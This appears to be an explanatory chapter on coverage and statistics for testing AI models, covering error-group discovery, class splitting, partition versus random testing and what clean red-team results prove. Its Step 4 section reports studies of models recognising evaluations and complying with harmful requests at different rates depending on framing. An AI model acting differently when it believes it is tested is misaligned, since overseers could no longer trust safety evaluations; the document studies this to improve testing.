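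Later comparisons agree that the choice of method matters a great deal. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, tested five existing methods on four image collections with known error groups. Among them were GEORGE, a 2020 method that clusters the network's activations separately for each correct label, and the method of *HiBug2* (2025), which looks for combinations of descriptive tags with many errors. The table gives the share of the ten most typical members that belonged to the known group, for ordinary networks:

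| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| k-means clustering | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |

GEORGE did far better than k-means, which clusters embeddings without using the correct labels. This somewhat supports crossing a model's classes with the specification, but GEORGE also reduces the activations to two dimensions first, which may explain part of the difference. Spotlight's scores may understate its performance, because it could have found real groups of errors that weren't on the list.

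Konforti and colleagues' method scored between 78 and 100 percent, but it works only on networks that first predict a list of human-chosen concepts and then base their answer on those concepts alone. Language models don't work this way. The method in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) doesn't need such a network, and it beat earlier methods on a public benchmark of 886 settings.

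Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean the classes were uniform. Land birds photographed over water are a known error group in Waterbirds, yet the network classified about 80 percent of them correctly. A tester can use a group like this to decide where to look, but a single test from it would probably pass.

#### Are the groups real?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 pictures and asked them to describe where an object detector performed badly. They then collected new pictures that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that kind of object.

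The descriptions were correct 73 percent of the time for Domino's groups, compared with 49 percent for those of another method, PlaneSpot, and 35 percent for random sets of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random sets was statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and for three-quarters of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least one student described the group differently from the others.

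Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall (60 percent compared with 61 percent). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out errors and leave out similar pictures that the detector got right. A tester should therefore try a description on new inputs before using it to split a class.

For language models the results are mixed. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) took school topics on which a model often failed and tested whether automatic methods could rediscover them. A second model scored how well the topics matched, from 1 to 5. Giving GPT-4o the questions that the model got wrong and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5 on average, depending on the model and the questions. One method that clusters embeddings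 scored between 2.4 and 3.1, and another between 1.7 and 4.5. In all of these school topics, at least a third of the model's answers were wrong. A safety tester may be looking for one dangerous answer in a thousand, which is much harder.

People can help by judging whether errors belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, describe GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London. The model may be confusing cold places with northern ones. It also got the direction from Ulaanbaatar to Paris wrong, and a person could confirm that the two errors look alike. Zhang and colleagues automated the choice of examples to show the person, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B on a collection of online comments. For one group, 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to identify members with 86 percent accuracy. Groups with a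 typical vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, were easier to identify than groups defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness. Dangerous requests in varied wording may be more like the second kind.

The number of groups is also a poor measure of how varied a model's failures are. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents an automated search for language-model errors, found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of error clusters. The paper interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more ways, but the algorithm may produce more clusters simply because it has more errors to divide.

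### Step 3: Fix the model or split the class

Suppose the search turns up a failure in a class where every earlier test passed. Cheng and Yan developed believed equivalence for this situation. Each input has exactly one value in each of several categories, such as whether there is a vehicle ahead, and inputs with the same value in every category form a class. The model's own class could be one of these categories. A model f demonstrates believed equivalence on a test set if

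evl(x, f(x)) = evl(x′, f(x′))

for any two tests x and x′ in the same class. The evaluation function, evl, can return a simple pass or fail, but it can also return something more detailed.

When a new test breaks this rule, Cheng and Yan would change the model if it is wrong, and split the class if the model is right and the class was too broad. In their example of a class that needs splitting, the network misses a white trailer truck in heavy snow. They would separate snowy scenes from others, and white vehicles from the rest. The rule then holds again because the missed truck has its own class, although the car still can't detect it.

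A safety tester should therefore report the failure whether or not they split the class. The developer can retrain the network or keep the car off snowy roads, and the tester can split the class so that the next suite includes a white truck in snow. Splitting alone is enough only if the difference in results is harmless. If the model's output is partly random, the tester should repeat both tests before reporting or splitting, since the results may differ by chance.

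Fixing one class may affect others. In a *HiBug2* experiment, fixing one group of errors also improved accuracy on groups that shared some of its tags.

#### Two ways to split

A refinement by cut replaces one value of a category with two, such as "white vehicle" and "other vehicle" in place of "vehicle". It succeeds if the new test no longer shares a class with any test that had a different result. A refinement by expansion adds a new category, such as snow, with one value for the new test and another for all the earlier ones. This always succeeds by definition, even if the category is only whether the input is this particular picture. The tester therefore still has to find a property that will also apply to future inputs.

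For numerical inputs, Cheng and Yan choose the cut automatically. They look for one that stays well away from existing tests and leaves a region around the new test where the evaluation doesn't change. For some networks, a solver can find the best cut exactly, but this is too slow for large ones. Their faster method moves in small steps from the new test towards each of the nearest existing tests until the evaluation changes. The shortest distance moved determines where to cut.

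Splitting a class can reduce coverage, because some of the new classes may have no tests. Fifty yes-or-no categories already make far too many classes to test, so Cheng and Yan require only that the suite include every combination of values for any t categories. If there are m categories with at most S values each, the number of tests this takes is at most

C(m, t) · S^t

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t categories out of m. For pairs among 50 yes-or-no categories, this is 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 tests. After a split, restoring full coverage takes at most C(m, t − 1) · S^t more, or 200 in this example.

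The true number can be much smaller. If snow is the new category, the suite needs snowy scenes that together cover both values of each of the other 50 categories. The new test covers one value of each, so one more snowy scene with all the opposite values would cover the rest, if such a scene is possible. The drawback, as with pairs of neurons, is that the suite can miss a failure that requires three conditions together.

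#### The driving experiments

Cheng and Yan tried automatic splitting on two small driving networks. One keeps a car in its lane using six inputs, including sideways speed and the previous steering angle. Each input began as a single interval, and the program cut it whenever two tests in the same class had different results.

| Tests so far | Intervals for each of the six inputs | Possible classes |
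|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| 10,000 | 31, 17, 13, 11, 6, 2 | 904,332 |
| 40,000 | 39, 21, 18, 13, 12, 3 | 6,899,256 |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 |

The last column is the product of the intervals that Cheng and Yan report. They point out that the number of cuts grows slowly after 40,000 tests, because most new tests agree with earlier ones. But 80,000 tests can cover less than 1 percent of 11.7 million classes. A class with only one test can't show a mix of passes and failures, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the classes have become uniform.

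The classes also depended on the order in which the program tried the inputs. Reversing the order reduced the number of possible classes after 1,000 tests from 50,960 to 15,552. The other network, which controls the speed of a car following another vehicle, reached 107,450 possible classes after 10,000 tests.

In both experiments, the evaluation function recorded only which of five ranges the output fell into, such as "strong left" or "straight". The program therefore searched for classes of inputs that the network treats alike, whether or not it steers correctly.

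#### Why verification can stop

Verification tools also split classes in response to counterexamples, but they can reach a point where they need no more splits. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) describes the standard approach, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The tool merges the states of a system into classes and allows a move between two classes if any of their members can make it. It then checks whether the merged system can reach a forbidden state. If it can't, neither can the original, and the proof is complete. If it can, the tool checks whether the original system could follow the same path. A path that exists only because of the merging is a false alarm, so the tool splits the classes that made it possible and tries again.

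Merging in this way can cause false alarms but can't hide a failure, whereas merging test inputs can.

Abate and colleagues use a different loop with the same advantage. A learner infers classes from sample states, and a solver searches the entire state space for a state that doesn't fit them. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and learns again. One of their example programs repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two integers from the larger until they are equal. The program stops for any two positive numbers, but runs forever for two different numbers that are zero or below. The solver can certify classes that separate these cases for infinitely many pairs.

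Someone testing a language model has no solver that can search all prompts, and often has no formal definition of a harmful answer for a solver to check. When a search finds no more contradictions, the classes may be uniform, or the search may be too weak to find the rest. Splitting until every class contains one test would remove all contradictions but save no work. The tester therefore has to stop without proof that the classes are uniform, and how much confidence is justified depends on the number of tests in each class.

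### Step 4: Compare the suite with real use

Finally, the tester runs the suite and a sample of real users' requests through the model, forms classes from the two sets combined, and lists the classes that contain real requests but no tests. Suppose the suite reaches 30 of 40 classes. If the other ten contain 2 percent of real requests, the suite includes at least one test for most kinds of ordinary use, but if they contain 40 percent, it misses much of that use. A class with few real requests may still be worth testing if its failures would be serious.

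The model's classes can reveal a gap that a human taxonomy would miss. A taxonomy sorts requests by content, so it puts a benchmark question about making a weapon in the same category as a real user's request for the same thing. If the model represents the two differently, a tester can see the difference in its activations, and the requests can fall into different classes. The model may then respond to a difference that should have no effect, whereas the danger in the previous section was that it ignores a difference that should change its answer.

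There is good evidence that such differences can change behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best model ranked a test conversation above a real one 71 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people. The researchers then gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when told a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2 percent when told the situation was real.

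Average compliance was lowest when the models were told the situation was real, which doesn't support the simple explanation that models behave well only during tests. Only 21 of the 140 differences for individual models were statistically significant, but some were large. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance with the same request by 30 percentage points.

#### What the activations distinguish

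It is less clear whether activations reflect testing itself or just the way tests are written. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The probes labelled almost all the original examples correctly. But when Devbunova had the ordinary requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, a probe labelled 94.5 percent of them as tests. Training on examples of both purposes in both formats reduced that share to 7.2 percent.

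That improvement may partly reflect the choice of data. The informal "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and the probe may have learned to recognize that collection. But even a gap caused only by format matters for coverage. If every test is multiple choice and users write free-form requests, the tests may all be in classes that users' requests seldom fall into.

Results also conflict on safety prompts. Neither probe labelled any AdvBench or HarmBench prompt as a test. But according to Devbunova, the probes in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests. A developer can't assume that either result will hold for a new model and a new suite.

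The layer and token from which the tester reads activations also matter. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers built probes for six models from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and differed only in whether it looked like a test or real use. In five models, the last token's vector best separated test prompts from real-use prompts in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, the separation was close to chance in all but the first few layers, so the researchers also tried averaging over all the tokens. Classes based on one token at one late layer could therefore miss the difference between test and real-use prompts in some models.

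A model's own judgement can also miss the difference between tests and real use. Nayan and colleagues found that probes could still separate the two almost perfectly after rewrites that pushed the models' explicit judgements below chance. But it is harder to detect when a model has recognized a test without saying so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median ranking score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. Directions found by contrasting pairs of prompts scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

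To fill gaps in coverage, the tester can grade the model's answers to real requests from the classes that the suite misses, without settling whether the model recognizes tests. The tester can also rewrite some existing tests to resemble real requests, check that they move to the classes that users' requests fall into, and see whether the model still passes. Outside testers usually can't do this for a commercial model because they don't have its users' requests or its activations.

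## How many tests each class needs and what a clean result shows

A tester who can't prove that the classes are uniform has to decide how many tests to run in each one, and whether to use classes at all. Random testing ignores them and draws prompts from the whole list. Software testers have long disagreed about which approach is better. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports that one textbook of the late 1970s called random testing probably the poorest method, while another recommended it for a program's final tests.

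### When classes beat random testing

Suppose a share θ of all inputs fail. The chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If the tester instead runs n₁ tests in class 1, which has failure rate θ₁, and so on up to class k, the chance is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × ... × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

Both formulas assume independent draws, so the same input can come up twice.

Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in 1984 by simulating programs with 25 or 50 classes and running one test per class. Each class had a 2 percent chance of failing on at least 98 percent of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9 percent. Partition testing had only a small advantage, even though these nearly uniform classes should have favoured it. According to Hamlet and Taylor, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes.

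The simulated failure rates help explain this. On average, the classes that almost always failed contributed about 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the others contributed about 2.4. More than half of the failures were therefore spread thinly across mixed classes, where a test chosen by class is no more likely to find a failure than a random one.

Hamlet and Taylor varied the original simulation in many ways, and random testing remained at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing. Making the classes somewhat more uniform had little effect. They concluded that partition testing does better only when it directs extra tests to places where failures are likely.

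If a model either passes or fails on all the prompts in a class, testing one prompt per class can find failures more often than random testing, even when the tester doesn't know which classes will fail. Suppose there are ten classes, each with an independent 1 percent chance that the model fails on every prompt in it, and one class contains almost all the prompts. Ten random tests will nearly always come from the large class, so they find a failure in about 1 percent of models. One test per class finds a failure in 9.6 percent. Gutjahr (1999) proved that when the classes' failure rates are uncertain but have the same expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of classes.

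Partition testing can also do much worse than random testing. Suppose 1,000 prompts form one class of 910 and nine classes of 10, and three prompts in the large class fail. One test per class has a 0.33 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 2.97 percent for ten random tests. If the three failures are all in one small class instead, one test per class has a 30 percent chance of finding one.

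Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the classes are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu (1994) showed in *On the relationship between partition and random testing* that the guarantee also holds for classes of different sizes if the tester tests the same share of each class's inputs. They later proved that no other rule for dividing tests among classes has this guarantee for every program.

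With 100 tests for the uneven classes above, this rule gives 91 to the large class and one to each small class. If the three failures are in the large class, the chance of finding one is 27 percent, the same as for 100 random tests. If they are in a small class, the chance is at least 30 percent. The guarantee is useful, but the gain may be small. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, testers divided the inputs of published programs into as many equal classes as they had tests. This method was about 7.5 percent more effective than random testing on average, and 27 percent at best.

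### Dividing a fixed budget

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts in ten equal classes, the model wrongly answers three of the 100 prompts in one class. Even if the tester runs 30 prompts from that class, the chance of missing all three failures is

(70 × 69 × 68) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 34 percent

A 95 percent chance of finding one takes 63 tests, and certainty takes 98.

The tester doesn't know which class to examine so closely. With 100 tests in total, running ten per class finds a failure 27 percent of the time. The tester could instead pick one class at random, run 91 tests in it, and run one in each of the other nine. This almost always finds a failure if the chosen class is the mixed one, but only 3 percent of the time otherwise. The average is 13 percent, so concentrating the tests on a random class about halves the chance of finding a failure.

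With more classes, the tester may have to choose between visiting them all and sampling a few in depth. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts in 100 equal classes, only one class contains failures, and the tester can afford 100 tests:

| How the tester uses 100 tests | Chance if the whole class fails | Chance if 3 of its 100 prompts fail |
|---|---|---|
| One test in every class | 100% | 3.0% |
| Ten tests in each of ten random classes | 10% | 2.7% |
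| Random prompts from the whole list | 64% | 3.0% |

Testing every class is the best choice if the classes are uniform, and does no harm if they aren't. Chen and colleagues give a simple procedure for allocating any remaining tests. After running one test in every class, the tester repeatedly adds a test to the class with the smallest share of its members tested. The tester can stop at any point, and if the budget is large enough, the number of tests in each class will be close to proportional to the class's size.

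A class should get more tests than this rule gives it if an audit has found a harmful request there and the model usually complies with requests in that class, or if its failures would do more damage. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and coauthors for tests that find no failures. The bound on the expected cost of failures is tightest when the number of tests in each class is proportional to its share of real use multiplied by the cost of a failure. A class with 1 percent of use and a failure cost of 50 would get as many tests as a class with 50 percent of use and a failure cost of 1.

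#### Allocation for estimating a failure rate

Many recent papers on testing language models instead divide the budget to estimate an average score accurately. The standard method, Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in a class proportional to the size of the class multiplied by the standard deviation of its results (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For pass-or-fail results with failure rate θᵢ, the standard deviation is √(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)), so a class where half the prompts fail gets the most tests for its size, and a class where all the prompts pass or all fail gets none.

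Dividing tests among classes can make estimates more accurate than random sampling. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several rules for doing this on a general-knowledge benchmark. Giving each class the same number of tests, or a number proportional to its size, reduced squared error to about 91 percent of that from random sampling. Using the classes' estimated standard deviations to set the numbers reduced it to about 84 percent.

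But nobody knows the true standard deviations before testing, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes a first round of tests to estimate them and a second round that follows the formula. It applies this to repeated runs of individual questions, but a tester could use the same procedure for classes.

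The procedure can go badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose the tester runs ten prompts from each class in the first round. The class with three failures in 100 passes all ten tests 73 percent of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns it no more tests. A safety tester using this method needs to guarantee every class some tests in the second round, even if it had no failures in the first.

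A few passing tests don't show that a class is safe. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models' weaknesses, uses 25 clusters and treats three tests per cluster as the minimum for a reliable failure rate. Three tests may reveal a cluster where the model often fails, but in a class where it fails on 3 percent of inputs, the model would pass all three 91 percent of the time.

### Drawing images until every class appears

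A tester with a list of prompts can sort them into classes before running any tests, but someone testing a camera system may have to draw images at random until every class has appeared. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes this sampling method for driverless freight trains, which need a neural network to recognize obstacles on the track.

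The network's answers determine the classes. Two images that the network calls obstacles belong to the same class if and only if one can change gradually into the other without passing through an image it calls "no obstacle". Each class is therefore a connected region of images.

Finding how many draws it takes to visit every class is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who collect a full set of coupons by buying packets at random. If a random image falls in class i with probability pᵢ, the average number of draws is

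E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × ... × (1 − e^(−pₖx))] dx

The formula comes from treating images as arriving at random times, one per second on average. The chance that class i has appeared by time x is 1 − e^(−pᵢx), and the product of these chances is the chance that all the classes have appeared. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that the tester is still waiting at time x, and adding up this chance over all times gives the average wait.

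Visiting all of 32 equally likely classes takes about 130 draws on average, and 203 draws give a 95 percent chance of visiting them all. A rare class makes full coverage take much longer. A class with probability 0.001 takes 1,000 draws on average to appear, and 2,995 draws give a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

#### The obstacles the network misses

The regions described so far contain only images that the network calls obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore add a class, u, for real obstacles that the network fails to detect. They assume a probability for u, recalculate how many draws they need to visit every class including u, and extend the test to that length. If u still hasn't appeared, they conclude that the original classes are complete.

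That conclusion depends on the assumed probability, because a rarer kind of missed obstacle could remain. The other classes also do little to help find it. Every image in the test database shows an obstacle, so an image in any of the original classes passes and an image in u fails. The chance that n random images all miss u is (1 − p_u)ⁿ, however many other classes there are, so testing for u is the same as ordinary random testing for failures.

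*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later 2023 report by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, develops the method further. It includes classes of images that the network gets wrong and estimates the probability of each class. The researchers calculated that random testing without classes would need about 370,000 images to estimate an error rate near 4 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9 percent confidence, and that the test covering every class would need about 450,000. They consider a 4 percent error rate acceptable for one network because the train would combine several independent detectors.

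Using equivalence classes this way makes the suite about a fifth larger. Peleska and colleagues argue that the extra images are worthwhile because it is hard to show that a random sample has exercised the network's internal structure. They also conclude from simulations that any class the test missed would have a probability of at most 0.00001. Simple random sampling gives a similar limit. If none of 450,000 independent images falls in a given class, that class has a probability below 0.000007, with 95 percent confidence.

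The method also relies on uniform classes. The report labels each class as correct or as a type of error from one representative image, then counts later images under their class's label. But a path could lead from an empty track to a track with a truck on it while the network's output stays "no obstacle". If both images were in a class represented by the empty track, the test would count the missed truck as correct.

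These numbers come from calculations with assumed class probabilities. As future work, Peleska and colleagues planned to train a network on real and artificial railway images and then apply both tests.

### What zero failures shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a set of tests with no failures shows about a model's failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes on all n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification, since the tester might wrongly declare the model safe.

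| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all of them is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent, but a model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would also produce a clean result more than half the time.

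Kaur also measures how far a clean result should change a tester's beliefs. If a tester thinks failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely, 520 passes lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 percent. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers it only to 44 percent, because a model with either rate would probably pass every test.

A clean result gives an upper bound on the failure rate. With 95 percent confidence, zero failures in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57 percent, and zero in 2,100 puts it below 0.14 percent. For large n, the bound after n clean prompts is about 3/n. For a single passing test, the exact bound is 95 percent, so one clean test gives almost no information about the rest of its class unless the tester has another reason to think the model treats those inputs alike.

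#### When the prompts are not independent

These bounds assume independent prompts, but many test suites contain groups of prompts written from the same template. If a model refuses one prompt in such a group, it will probably refuse the others too. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for an exact bound.

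The same problem arises when an expert tries to break a model through a long series of prompts, choosing each one in light of the last reply. According to Kaur, a hundred such prompts count as one trial because they depend on each other. One trial can still be very informative. Suppose the procedure breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passes on a benchmark where an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one fails half as often. Improving the search can therefore help more than adding prompts, but the tester has to measure how often the procedure breaks models known to be unsafe.

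A bound also applies only to the kind of prompts the tester sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A tester making a claim about users' requests therefore has to sample those requests or show that the test prompts represent them. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks, which are also unlike ordinary use.

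### What a shorter suite gives up

If a model passes 2,995 prompts drawn independently at random from the prompts of interest, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent. To save money on the next version, the tester divides the prompts into 32 classes of about the same size and runs one random prompt from each. If all 32 pass, the tester can say with the same confidence only that the failure rate is below 8.9 percent.

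If the classes are uniform for the new version, the tester loses nothing, but the 32 passes can't show that they are. More passing tests in each class would be evidence that failures are rare, and would lower the upper bound, but they wouldn't show that any remaining failures fill whole classes.

Unless the tester can prove that the classes are uniform, the best evidence of uniformity comes from models that fail. Suppose the tester runs the full suite on an earlier version of the model, and it fails on 90 prompts. If those failures make up one entire class, the classes separated passes from failures in at least one case. If the failures are spread over 20 classes, the tester has good reason not to shorten the suite. Deliberately faulty versions of the model could provide more cases.

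This evidence may not apply to a retrained model, so the tester should occasionally rerun the full suite. For a version tested only with the short suite, the safe choice is to report the higher upper bound.

### What a coverage report should state

A report of "100 percent coverage, no failures" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models found only one measurement that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None reported how strongly the results depended on each other.

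Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a chat assistant released in 2023, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful.

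A report based on a model's own classes should also explain how the tester made them. The table below fills in the main items for an imaginary test of a chat assistant.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Layer and token | Layer 16, last token of the user's request |
| Tolerance or grouping rule | Nearest of 32 cluster centres, with no maximum distance; centres computed from a separate set of 5,000 prompts |
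| Number of classes | 32, of which the suite visited 30 |
| Tests per class | 1 to 31; 300 prompts drawn at random from a list of 6,000, with one run each |
| Failure condition | The assistant complies with a request that two people labelled "should refuse" |
| Result | No failures in 300 trials; failure rate on the list below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence |
| Evidence of uniformity | A full run on the previous version found 26 uniform classes and 6 mixed ones |

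A looser tolerance can raise coverage without adding a test. If the tester merged the 32 clusters into ten, the same 300 prompts might cover all ten. The failure condition also matters, because classes that are uniform for one kind of failure may be mixed for another. Six classes in this example are mixed, so one passing test doesn't show that the rest of its class would pass. The tester should rely instead on the 1 percent bound, which comes from random sampling and would be the same without any classes.
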